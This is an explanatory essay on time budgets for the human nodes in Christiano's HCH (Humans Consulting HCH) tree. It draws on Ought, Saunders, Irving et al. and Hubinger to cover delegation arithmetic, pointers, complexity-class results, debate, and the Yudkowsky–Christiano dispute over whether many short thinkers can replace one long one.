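# Time budgets for the humans in an HCH tree

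## What HCH is and what a node's time budget means

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized procedure for answering questions. One person receives a question and may put smaller questions to copies of themselves. Each copy may do the same, so a tree of copies grows under the original question. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), described the idea in a short January 2016 post of the same name, which he republished in 2018. Alignment researchers use the tree as a model of what someone could work out with an enormous amount of help from copies of themselves. The quality of that help depends partly on how long each copy may think, and proposals range from minutes to days.

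### The definition, and a small tree

Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. When Hugh consults it, he gets the answer of a second Hugh, who could consult a third. Nobody can build this machine, and real systems can at most approximate it.

Each copy of the human working on one question is a node, and a question that a node passes to a new node is a subcall. A new node doesn't remember what the other nodes have read or thought. It sees only a workspace, which holds its question, its notes, and any subquestions it has asked, with their answers.

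Ought, a research organisation that studied this sort of delegation, uses a multiplication as its example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The top node's question is "What is 351 × 5019?" It asks one fresh node for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, and asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Then it asks a third node to add these two numbers and one more 5019, gets 1,761,669, and replies with that. Ought's version has two levels. We can invent a third by supposing that the node asked for 300 × 5019 asks another node for 3 × 5019, receives 15,057 and appends two zeros, while the node asked for 50 × 5019 asks for 5 × 5019 and appends one. The tree now has six nodes on three levels, and the node that multiplied by 3 helped answer the top node's question without knowing what it was.

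The procedure doesn't have to be as mechanical as arithmetic examples suggest. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader named Vaniver describes a node that can't prove a mathematical conjecture but could if it had lemmas A, B and C, so it asks for each. The node asked to prove lemma A is also stuck and asks for three smaller lemmas. The node asked to prove the first of those sees a proof and writes it down. Vaniver was answering a worry about how the process ever stops. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated, the questions shrink until someone can answer them. A node may also report that it made no progress, which still gives its parent something to use.

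There is a mathematical version of the same worry. In an earlier essay, *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano writes J for an oracle that answers questions and R[J] for the answers a person would give with J to consult. The oracle reflects the person's considered judgment if

J = R[J],

that is, if consulting it leads the person to exactly the answers it already gives. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer at random. It does not guarantee that there is only one. Christiano accepted this in the discussion of the 2016 post: where chains of subquestions need not end, the choice of person does not settle what HCH answers, and ruling out the bad solutions takes further work. A limit on the number of levels removes the ambiguity. The lowest nodes must then answer unaided, and the answers on every level above follow from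 theirs.

### What the tree is for

The first use of HCH is as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgment. A person's answer to a hard question depends on what they happen to have read and how long they had to answer. We would rather know what they would say after settling every related question. Christiano's earlier essay uses the example of a flight's length, which depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew. The crew's competence depends in turn on each crew member, and so on. HCH turns "after settling every related question" into a procedure. In 2016, Christiano thought it was the best available precise specification of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he conceded that it had plenty of problems.

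The definition of HCH doesn't guarantee that a tree of people who each think briefly will reach the conclusion that one person would reach after thinking for years. Anyone who expects this accepts some form of factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small pieces that people can understand separately. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the term for mechanisms that break reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, and leaves open which tasks these mechanisms could not do.

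The second use is in training AI systems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, where human demonstrations and ratings give no reliable training signal. It proposes Iterated Amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. In each round, a person works on a problem with the help of several copies of the current model (amplification). A new model then learns to produce the slower team's answers directly (distillation) and becomes the assistant in the next round. In the notation of Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a, and distillation lowers it to X + a − d, so a round improves the system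 only if a is larger than d.

If distillation lost nothing and the rounds continued forever, the assistants would behave like further copies of the person, with assistants of their own, which is HCH. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), therefore treats the tree as a bound on the method, so a system trained this way should not be expected to achieve anything that a person could not achieve by delegating to copies of themselves. The tree's time limit also applies in practice, because a model that learns from people who worked for fifteen minutes at a stretch learns what people do in fifteen minutes, and anything more has to come from the way the pieces of work combine.

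### Time, number of nodes and depth

Christiano's 2016 definition sets no time limit. Hugh answers "as he would", whether that takes him a minute or a month. Rafael Harth pointed out in a later comment on the post that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the person h and the time t that each copy has to think. The time a node spends waiting for the tree below it doesn't count toward t. Anyone who wants to say what HCH can do has to pick t first, and the definition gives no basis for choosing it.

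Node time (T) is the working time that one node gets for its question, not counting time it spends waiting. It is easy to confuse with the call budget and depth. The call budget (B) is the total number of nodes that a question and everything below it may use. Depth is the number of levels from the top node to the lowest.

Ought's notation separates the first two. A worker H has 15 minutes for a task, and f(x, n) is a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to H. Here T is fixed at 15 minutes and B is n. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. With a single call, the procedure solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes. B doesn't determine how multiple calls are arranged. They can form a line, in which each worker improves the previous worker's notes, or a tree, in which workers make subcalls of their own. Even trees with the same B can have very different depths. For example,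 seven nodes can be one person with six helpers, or a chain in which each person except the last consults one other.

When every node above the lowest level makes k subcalls and the tree has d levels, the number of nodes is

B = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1),

and the total working time is at most T × B. The table applies this to two examples from the literature. The first is a thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, in which a person with 15 minutes can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies who also have 15 minutes each, first without and then with assistants of their own. The second comes from the reader cousin_it, who asked under Christiano's post what a tree with one day per person, ten queries each and ten levels could do. The last two columns are arithmetic for illustration. They assume that every node makes all its subcalls and uses all its time, and that the top node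 counts as the first level.

| Example | T | Subcalls per node | Levels | Nodes (B) | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, one step | 15 minutes | 100 | 2 | 101 | about 25 hours |
| Ought, two steps | 15 minutes | 100 | 3 | 10,101 | about 2,525 hours |
| cousin_it, under Christiano's post | 1 day | 10 | 10 | about 1.1 billion | about 3 million years |

Christiano replied to cousin_it with a guess that such a tree is roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes can use pointers, which are labels that let a node pass on data without reading it. He added that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Both had the same billion nodes in mind, so their disagreement was about T, specifically whether any number of people can make up for none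 of them having more than a day.

In a real system the three quantities compete for the same resource. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone can pay for 1,000 hours of human work and lets each node make ten subcalls. At 15 minutes per node the money buys 4,000 nodes, enough to fill four levels and part of a fifth. At eight hours per node it buys 125, enough to fill three levels with a few left over, so giving each person more time means fewer levels of delegation. (How a node should divide its share of B among its subcalls is a separate problem that arises at any T.) The ideal HCH has no such tradeoff, because B is unlimited. The only remaining constraints are the person and T, so an argument about what HCH can do in principle is largely an argument about T.

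### The budgets in the literature

The most common figure is Ought's 15 minutes. *Factored Cognition* describes this as enough time to look things up, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but not to answer a question about spontaneously broken supersymmetry without having heard of that part of physics. Harth uses an hour as his example when he asks whether HCH could reach superhuman performance, which he thinks is unclear. Saunders gives a range of 15 minutes to a day. Another illustration of amplification uses one person instead of a tree. The person starts with a day to think, and each step doubles the time, so thirteen steps come to 8,192 days, or about 22 years. The day is only a starting unit, and the person keeps everything they have learned throughout, which a tree of separate nodes cannot do.

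The longest figure, which is also the oldest, comes from *implementing our considered judgment*, where Christiano gives the person "a few days" with the oracle. He argues that a four-year-old with the same oracle would do no better on political economy than with a knee-jerk reaction, because the child would not know to ask how to approach the question. An adult would know to ask, but with only a few seconds would have no time to process the reply. This argument supports a minimum but doesn't rule out any budget between seconds and days. The other figures have less support and are best read as working assumptions. Ought stipulates its 15 minutes as part of the set-up, and Saunders gives his range as his impression from Christiano's posts.

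Saunders distinguished two pictures of the node because he thought readers were mixing them up, and his range applies to the one he called a high-bandwidth overseer. This is a person who can read as much of the input and the results of subcalls as fits into the available time, and who takes requests in ordinary language and tries to be helpful. The hard question for this overseer is whether tasks break into pieces of the right size. Saunders's test case is whether someone could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and have only 15 minutes each with the book.

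A low-bandwidth overseer can see only inputs from a fixed set, small enough that people could check the overseer's behaviour on every input, and passes everything else along by pointer. This restriction is meant to keep out attacks, which are inputs that make a node stop cooperating with the rest of the tree. The set sizes Saunders reports from Christiano range from probably safe to probably unsafe, and correspond to somewhere between 10 and 38 words of ordinary English.

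A short T does not turn a high-bandwidth overseer into a low-bandwidth one. At an assumed reading speed of 200 words a minute, a person with 15 minutes can read 3,000 words, around a hundred times what even the larger of those sets allows. T hardly matters for the low-bandwidth overseer, since a table of prepared answers could replace the person. It does matter for the high-bandwidth overseer. A longer T lets a node read a whole chapter, notice that a subanswer makes no sense and try a second approach, but it also exposes the node to more material that could mislead or corrupt it.

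## What the clock counts and how short a budget can be

Node time excludes the minutes a node spends waiting for answers, and a large tree could not work without that rule. If the clock kept running during subcalls, a top node with 15 minutes would need every answer back within those 15 minutes, so its helpers would have to finish sooner, and their helpers sooner still. Ought concludes that the top node's time would then cap the time of the entire tree, which would defeat the purpose of subcalls. Helpers working in parallel could together spend more time than the top node has, but they couldn't delegate very far, because each level would have to finish in the time the level above had left.

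In the idealized tree, a person's time freezes by definition during each subcall, as Harth notes under Christiano's post, so waiting doesn't use up the budget. Freezing is impossible with real people, so anyone who runs a tree with them has to choose a substitute, and that choice affects how short a budget can be.

### Three ways to stop the clock

The simplest substitute in Ought's taxonomy is to pause the clock and let the same person wait. They return with the problem still in mind, but they have also been free to think about it while waiting. If the subcalls take an hour, someone with an official 15 minutes has had 75 minutes to think about the question. Ought objects that this extra time breaks one of the project's key constraints. Giving them other work in the meantime would only partly help, because people sometimes solve a problem after setting it aside. The hard cases in *Factored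 Cognition* include people who give up on a puzzle, go to bed, and know the answer in the shower the next day.

A stricter arrangement pauses the clock and also replaces the person. One worker reads the question, leaves notes and asks a subquestion. When the answer comes back, a new worker opens the same workspace and continues until the next subcall. No worker gains time by waiting, but whatever the first worker understood and didn't write down is lost. Ought considers this probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes. How much the loss matters surely depends on the question. A successor who finds "351 × 5019" and the line "300 × 5019 = 1,505,700" needs nothing else, but one who finds the proof of a lemma also needs to know why the first worker wanted that lemma, and that kind of hunch is harder to put in a note.

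The person at a node can also write a short program before asking anything, such as "add the two answers, then add 5019", and let it combine the answers. The person doesn't return when the answers arrive, so there is no clock to pause. This restricts nodes to work that Ought calls "tail-recursive with respect to human computation", meaning that the person's last act is to hand the problem over, so nobody at that node can notice an odd answer and ask something else.

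Ought prefers replacing the person, though it doesn't argue for this at length. The preference seems right. If people wait, T no longer measures how long anyone has thought about a question, and if a fixed program combines the answers, that step no longer involves human judgement.

Replacement leaves open whether the workers at one node share 15 minutes or get 15 minutes each. If each has their own clock, a question with four subcalls, asked one after another, passes through five people who have up to 75 minutes between them. Ought uses both kinds of limit. *Factored Cognition* suggests about 15 minutes for each workspace and expects a single action, such as asking one subquestion, to take a few minutes at most. The taxonomy also considers giving each worker 15 minutes to make a single change to a workspace, instead of having one person take several actions. No individual thinks for more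 than 15 minutes under any of these rules, but the rules differ in how much work can go into a question before somebody replies to it.

### Nodes that can be consulted again

In the basic tree, a node replies once and disappears. A variant that Christiano named strong HCH allows follow-up messages. In Ought's version, a parent writes to a node, @1, and gets back a reply and a pointer to @2, which is the same node after the exchange. The parent can then write any number of times to @2, which has seen the first message, or to @1, which has not.

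T could mean the time for one message or the time over a node's whole life. If T is per message, a parent who sends 100 messages to the same node at 15 minutes each gives one person 25 hours on one problem. The parent could write "carry on" each time instead of dividing the question, and the result would no longer depend on factored cognition. A lifetime limit prevents this, because time spent on the first message counts against the second. It also restricts follow-ups. A node with 15 minutes that has given two seven-minute replies has one minute left.

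With real people the loophole is narrower than it looks, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume from it several times. Ought again relies on replacement, with a different worker handling each message and the workspace as the only memory. Notes from 25 hours of work can still pile up, but a newcomer with 15 minutes can read at most 3,000 words of them, and only by doing nothing else. A per-message clock is therefore tolerable when every message goes to a new person. If the node is a computer program whose state can be saved exactly, the designer has to set the limit over the node's lifetime instead, or at least over each thread of messages.

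### How many subcalls fit into a node's time

Suppose that one person stays with each question and the clock stops while they wait. The node needs q minutes to read its question, c minutes to write its reply, and s minutes for each subcall, which covers writing the subquestion and reading the answer. The largest number of subcalls it can make is

b = (T − q − c) / s, rounded down.

The table uses made-up values of q = 2, c = 3 and s = 2.5, so the results computed from them are also only illustrative. Two minutes is enough to read about 400 words. The fourth column allots half of T to thinking and half to overhead. The last column shows the number of nodes on the lowest level after five rounds of delegation (six levels including the top node), assuming every node makes as many subcalls as it can.

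| Node time (T) | Share of T for reading the question and replying | Most subcalls (b) | Most subcalls if half of T is for thinking | Nodes on the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% | 0 | 0 | no tree |
| 7.5 minutes | 67% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 15 minutes | 33% | 4 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 60 minutes | 8% | 22 | 10 | about 5.2 million |
| 8 hours | 1% | 190 | 94 | about 248 billion |

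At 5 minutes, each person can only read the question and reply, so the tree cannot branch. At 7.5 minutes, each person can consult one other, which gives a chain. Branching starts at 10 minutes. At 15 minutes, the top node has 4 helpers, and the levels below them have 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 nodes. The whole tree has 1,365 nodes and up to 341 hours of working time.

This 15-minute tree is weaker than its size suggests. Five minutes of fixed overhead and four subcalls at 2.5 minutes each take up all 15 minutes, so nobody above the lowest level has any time to think. They would have to know at once how to divide the question and how to combine the answers. If each node keeps five minutes for thinking, b falls from 4 to 2, and five rounds of delegation reach only 32 nodes on the lowest level. Ten rounds with two subcalls each would again reach 1,024, but the tree would need 2,047 nodes instead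 of 1,365. So above the threshold for branching, giving people time to think mostly means making the tree deeper, with the drawback that every answer from the bottom passes through more people on its way up.

Two examples from the literature leave very different amounts of time for thinking. In Ought's thought experiment, a person with 15 minutes delegates up to 100 tasks. After five minutes of fixed overhead, they have six seconds for each subcall, so they spend almost all their time delegating. Six seconds is only realistic if they can issue many subcalls with one instruction. At 2.5 minutes each, 100 subcalls would need a T of four and a quarter hours. In cousin_it's example, each person has a day and ten queries. The overhead takes 30 minutes, which leaves 7.5 hours of an eight-hour day for thinking.

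The formula changes again if a new worker takes over after each subcall. If the newcomer needs two minutes to read the workspace and the workers share one clock, each subcall takes 4.5 minutes, and b drops to 2 for a 15-minute budget and 12 for an hour. Asking all the subquestions at once requires only one handover and allows 3 subcalls in 15 minutes, but then no subquestion can depend on an earlier answer.

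If each worker has a separate clock, the minimum budget falls. A worker who takes two minutes to read the workspace and three to write a reply needs five minutes, and one who reads it and asks a single subquestion needs less. Workers with five minutes each can run a tree with any number of branches, provided the workspace stays short enough to read in two minutes. The same five minutes allowed no tree when one person had to handle the whole question. A claim that a budget is too short for delegation therefore needs to state what the clock counts.

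The value of s also matters a great deal, and it is the least certain of the three. Halving it to 1.25 minutes raises b from 4 to 8 in a 15-minute node. After five rounds, the lowest level would have 32,768 nodes, 32 times as many as with b = 4. Shortening the messages between nodes helps a lot when T is small.

### Passing data along without reading it

Pointers let one node refer another to text that is too long to write or read within T. Without them, people have to write and read everything that passes between nodes within that time. Ought points out that such a tree can't even sort a list of a million elements, because nobody could communicate the list to the first node. A person also couldn't ask why the protagonist crashed the car in a certain book, because the question would have to contain the book. Nor could they delegate the writing of a long essay, because the reply would be too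 large to pass back.

In Ought's scheme, a message is text that can contain pointers to other messages, which can contain pointers of their own. A node that receives "What is [1] × [2]?" can pass [1] and [2] to its helpers without looking at them, or expand one of them to see its value. A book is represented as a linked list, where each piece holds a few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Ought expects people with short limits and pointers to work rather like computer programs much of the time. A node might apply an operation to every item of a list without knowing what the operation or the items are.

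The contents of a pointer never change, so a node that wants a different version of some data makes a new object. If one node could alter data that a distant node relied on, a person working in a single workspace could not tell what effects their edits would have. Because the contents are fixed, everyone can follow the same instruction, to return whatever is most helpful to the node that asked.

With pointers, T still limits how much one person reads, but it no longer limits how much data the tree can handle. For example, one person reading a book of 100,000 words at 200 words a minute needs more than eight hours. A node on the lowest level of the 15-minute tree has ten minutes left after reading its question and writing its reply. That is enough for 2,000 words, so 50 such nodes can cover the book. With four subcalls per node, three rounds of delegation produce 64. This assumes that somebody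 has stored the book as a tree of sections, so that a node can pass a quarter of its part to each subcall without paging through the text. The lowest nodes together read every word, but none of them reads more than 2% of the book, and the nodes above them see only what they report.

### The theoretical minimum

With pointers and subcalls, people who each do almost nothing can together carry out any computation. Ought's argument for this uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head over one of the cells, an internal state, and a fixed table of rules. For each state and symbol under the head, the rules specify the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on the tape.

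Each node in the tree performs one step. The person sees the state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the rest of the tape on either side. They look up the rule, make the change, and pass the new situation to a fresh node as a subcall. The node that finishes the computation returns the result, and the others forward it.

Suppose people add one to a binary number on a tape, each handling one symbol. Two rules are enough unless the number is all ones. If the symbol is 1, write 0 and move left. If it is 0, write 1 and stop. Nobody has to know that the tape holds a number to follow these rules. On 1011, which is eleven, the first person starts at the right-hand end, finds a 1, writes 0 and passes the tape on. The second person does the same. The third finds a 0, writes 1 and stops, and the tape reads 1100, which is twelve.

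Each person made at most one subcall, so a chain is enough and the tree doesn't have to branch. The messages also stay equally short however long the tape is, because the tape sits behind pointers. The smallest workable T is then the time it takes to read a few symbols, look up a rule and write a few symbols. That might be a minute. Ought mentions another route to the same result, in which people act out an interpreter for the programming language Scheme. (The argument assumes that people may see whatever symbols the computation calls for. Whether it survives when nodes may only see inputs from a safe list is a separate question.)

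This result establishes much less than it may seem to, partly because it doesn't address how long the computation would take. At one minute per step, people would need about 1,900 years to do what a processor running a billion steps a second does in one second. Adding more people wouldn't shorten this, since each step needs the result of the one before.

Ought is willing to accept inefficiency like this, and worse. To update a probability distribution on new evidence, *Factored Cognition* suggests listing every possible outcome, removing those that don't fit and rescaling the rest, which is infeasible with many variables. Ought accepts this because it plans never to run such trees in full, but to train a model to imitate their answers. It notes, however, that if a task needs an exponentially large number of actions, automating 90% of them still leaves it out of reach. Models would have to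 replace whole subtrees, and learn to do so from a feasible amount of data.

A more serious gap is that the argument assumes the program already exists. Whoever wrote the two rules for adding one understood binary numbers. Ought says that if the tree fails at some problem, it is because it couldn't come up with the right program by putting short tasks together, not because it couldn't run that program. One of Ought's examples is judging whether two sentences contradict each other, which a fluent reader does without effort. A method that also works for a language none of the nodes speak might have to compute the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its parts. Ought says that finding the right decomposition is then substantially harder than the original task.

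Its proposed remedy is to use the tree to search for the program. The top node first asks what approach to take to problem #1 and receives a pointer, #2. It then asks for the result of applying approach #2 to problem #1. With a larger call budget for the question about approaches, the method can differ radically from anything the top node would have tried. A node can also ask how best to search for approaches. This may work well, but the universality argument doesn't support it. At some point a person has to recognize a promising approach within T, and it is an open question whether that skill can be split up.

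### The tree as a complexity class

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory they require, which gives a finer measure of what the tree can do. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. A problem is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

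In *AI safety via debate*, the standard reference, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) mainly study a different scheme, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They replace the person with a polynomial-time algorithm and prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose this algorithm so that optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. They then match amplification to PSPACE, which is also the class of problems that polynomial-time steps can solve by calling one another to a polynomial depth. HCH with polynomial-time nodes and a polynomial number of levels has this structure.

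Memory is the right measure here because a single worker who takes one branch at a time only has to keep the workspaces on the path from the top to the current node, even though the tree may have exponentially many nodes. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes up to 2ⁿ. In a tree, each node needs only two subcalls, one to get the count for each half of its range, and then adds the two answers. The splitting continues until each range contains one number. For n = 20, the lowest level has about a million numbers, but the worker has only 21 workspaces open at a time.

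These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The algorithm that stands in for the person follows its instructions without error and can differ from problem to problem. The AI models have unlimited computing power, and the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues stress that the results "are analogies only", and that they don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. The results do give them hope that the limits of human supervision need not be the limits of the system.

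In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger proved that HCH reaches at least PSPACE if nodes exchange only ordinary text. In that proof, each node performs one step of a Turing machine and copies the entire tape into its subcall, so the tape has to be short enough to copy. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised this lower bound to EXP, the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

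The improved proof works because no node handles the whole tape. To find the machine's state after step i, a node asks for the state after step i − 1, the symbol that was then under the head, and the symbols on either side. Those nodes ask about step i − 2, and so on back to the start. Step numbers are short even when the computation is long, since step one trillion takes only 13 digits to write. With pointers, the tape can become a linked list of any length, and HCH reaches R, the class of all problems that some algorithm is sure to decide eventually. This is a more formal version of the one-step-per-node argument.

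The EXP result takes so much work for two reasons. The tree is as deep as the computation is long, whereas Irving and colleagues assumed a polynomial depth, and the same questions recur at many different nodes. Even if the number of nodes only doubled with each step back, a computation of 100 steps would need about 10³⁰ of them, although there are only around 20,000 different questions to ask about 100 steps and the cells the head could reach. Storing answers for reuse, which Ought proposes doing in practice, would remove most of the work, but this saving doesn't depend on T.

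A recent theorem about language models has the same structure and the same weaknesses. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*) consider a model that can call itself on a subtask in a fresh context and gets back only the answer. The amount of text the model can take in at once corresponds to a person's T. They prove that such a model, with room for about S symbols, can solve any problem that takes up to exponentially many steps in S. A model that works in one continuous context and periodically summarizes its notes can solve only problems that need about S symbols of memory, and calls that go only one level deep do not raise that limit.

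If this carries over to people, a tree can do more with a given T than a line of workers who pass on notes, but only if the tree is deep. (Pointers would change the comparison, since they let even a line of workers use unlimited memory.) Yang and colleagues add that the necessary depth may be exponential and that repeated subcalls may increase the total work. Recursion also doesn't shorten the input a call has to read, so if the answer is a single sentence in a long document, somebody still has to get to that sentence.

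Debate needs far less human time than HCH for some of the same problems because the debaters choose what the judge looks at. In the debate about primes, one side states the counts, the other points to the half of the range where the count is false, and after 20 rounds the judge tests one number instead of a million. Irving and colleagues make a similar comparison with holiday destinations. If the judge can compare any two places, two statements can settle a debate about the best one, because the second debater can win only by naming a better place. An amplification tree has to work through all the candidates. With four subcalls per node, choosing among 1,024 destinations takes five rounds of delegation.

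In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits a judge has to read in a debate. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of m logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate where the output is wrong. The judge checks only that gate, reading at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. More generally, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But these figures depend on an opponent who finds every error. HCH has no such opponent, so the figures are not evidence that its nodes could manage with a few seconds each.

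None of the results about HCH translates directly into minutes. A polynomial-time node may take longer when its question is longer. A node that needs n² seconds for a question of n words is polynomial-time, but it would take 15 minutes for 30 words, 25 hours for 300 words and more than 100 days for 3,000. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* accepted the polynomial-time person as an analogy but rejected the literal premise that people can solve every problem in P. He said he could solve small instances of a logic problem thought to be intractable in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although that task is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the input, not whether a person can finish it in the time available. With T fixed at 15 minutes, a node can take in only a limited amount, so larger problems have to arrive in pieces or behind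 pointers.

Irving and colleagues recognize that whether people do good work on such small pieces is an empirical question. They imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds for that judge, but they suspect that real people would do worse or make more mistakes. They also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The dispute narrows to one inference: if all left adjoints are unique and all forgetful functors are unique, then the left adjoint of a forgetful functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is could approve this step in under a minute. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

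## What is lost when nobody thinks for long

If factored cognition works as hoped, the only drawback of a short T is that the tree must be bigger. The tree has to do as well as serial reflection, in which one person works on one problem for months or years and keeps in mind what they have learned.

### One long thinker and many short ones

The argument for this hope usually has two steps. The first is that a person with enough time can answer almost any question that people can answer at all. The illustration with the doubling days makes this plausible, because its 22 years are about as long as a young expert has been alive, and someone with that much time should be able to catch up on a subject they had never studied. The second step replaces the years with many copies of the person. A business owner who can't draft a good contract could probably do it after a year of studying law, so perhaps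 an enormous number of copies of the owner could do it too, although none of them has a year.

The doubling illustration doesn't support the second step, because the same person keeps working throughout. Christiano's early posts don't argue for that step either. Critics have asked where the idea came from, since a tree of people who each think briefly looks more like an endless bureaucracy than a person with plenty of time. Those who use the comparison have mostly conceded this. They treat the comparison as an intuition and say the argument for safety needs only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert can be as capable as an expert.

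Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Christiano's proposal in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). In his replies, Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time to think.

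How well many copies working briefly can replace one person working for years depends on the question. Suppose someone who wants to buy a house considers 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and judges every neighbourhood on 20 features such as safety and price. With these made-up numbers, there are 120,000 judgments to make. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. A tree can easily divide this work among copies. One copy judges one feature of one neighbourhood, another combines the 20 judgments for that neighbourhood, and others compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left. The copy who looks up rents in one city doesn't need to know what another copy found about crime elsewhere. A contract is harder to divide, since whoever drafts the tenth clause needs to know what the first nine do and how courts read such clauses.

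### Long processes survive, continuous memory does not

Calling long thinking "serial" can mean that each step depends on earlier ones, or that the same mind carries out every step. A tree with a short T can still work through a very long series of dependent steps, but no single person in it can carry out the whole series.

The simplest way to chain short sessions is what Ought calls iteration. With three calls to a worker H on a task x, it looks like this:

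f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts with empty notes and hands over a partial answer, the next worker improves it, and the last one replies. Each worker can see from the numbers how many calls remain. Ought considers this much more powerful than a single call, as long as workers can read and write the notes in the time they have.

A tree can run the same process by halving it. Suppose a node has to arrange 1,024 sessions of work on a problem. It asks one helper for the first 512 sessions, receives a pointer to the resulting notes, and passes that pointer to a second helper for the next 512. Each helper splits its share the same way, and after ten rounds of halving, each node on the lowest level does a single session. At 15 minutes per session, this adds up to 256 hours of sequential work. Nodes on the higher levels make only two subcalls each and never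 have to read the notes. Ten more rounds would give about 262,000 hours, or 131 years of full-time work. Each new level doubles the number of steps, whereas the one-step-per-node chain in the universality argument needed a new level for every step.

The handovers take up some of this time. For illustration, the table assumes that each person spends the first five minutes of a session reading notes and the last five writing them.

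| Length of a session | Sessions in 256 hours | Rounds of halving | Time left for new thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,024 | 10 | 85 hours |
| 1 hour | 256 | 8 | 213 hours |
| 8 hours | 32 | 5 | 251 hours |
| One person throughout | 1 | 0 | 256 hours |

Three times as many sessions would make up for the lost hours. The greater problem is how little one session can pass to the next. In five minutes, a worker can read 1,200 words at 240 words a minute, which is a little faster than the speed assumed so far. In another five, they can write at most 200 words at 40 words a minute. After 1,024 sessions the notes could run to about 205,000 words, and a newcomer could read 0.6% of them. Pointers keep the rest available, but the newcomer has to know which parts to open. Someone who worked for 256 hours without a break wouldn't have all those words in mind either, but they would remember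 roughly where everything was, which approaches had looked promising, and why they gave up on the others.

### Learning a subject

This loss matters most when solving a problem requires learning something first, as in Saunders's textbook exercise. A student spends weeks on the earlier chapters and then uses their ideas without effort. A node with 15 minutes has to look everything up. Suppose a term in the exercise is defined using three earlier terms, each of those using three more, and so on for five layers. If none overlap, the node has 363 definitions to look up. At 40 words each, reading them takes an hour, four times what the node has, and reading a definition once is far from enough to be able to use it.

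A node might still solve the exercise without learning the subject. It can treat an unfamiliar term as a label, ask a helper what follows from its definition, and combine the answers. This seems likely to work for routine exercises, because the textbook has already divided the subject into definitions and theorems. It is harder to picture nodes inventing something new this way.

Yudkowsky chose his challenge with this loss in mind. Each copy of an agent runs for at most one day in total. The agent is smart but starts out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and can reach algebra by the end of its day. The challenge is to explain how a system of such agents would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature. For a network with a million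 parameters it has a trillion entries, so the method computes what it needs without writing the table out. Yudkowsky conceded that the method was out of date. He picked it because, although a second derivative resembles acceleration, he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let somebody without calculus use the method in a design.

Yudkowsky's challenge rules out having the agents execute a program for an artificial researcher, although by the universality argument they could in principle run one as clever as we like. The people executing the program would have no influence over what the system does. Yudkowsky compares such an agent to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows only English follows written rules that produce fluent Chinese replies. He can't express his own taste in restaurant orders because he doesn't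 know he is ordering. Yudkowsky argues that, in the same way, good people who can't understand Hessian-free optimization can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. His argument for safety rests on avoiding any step at which the system optimizes for something harmful, so it doesn't require each person to understand the whole. As for ability, he thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up tasks like this one without acting as "human transistors", and he hoped for good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked under the post two years later whether they had appeared, Christiano thought they hadn't. He reported reasonable progress, though much slower than he had hoped, on easier physics questions that he believed posed basically the same problems.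 Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had a weak intuition that many important tasks don't divide easily, but he was optimistic that experiments would settle the question.

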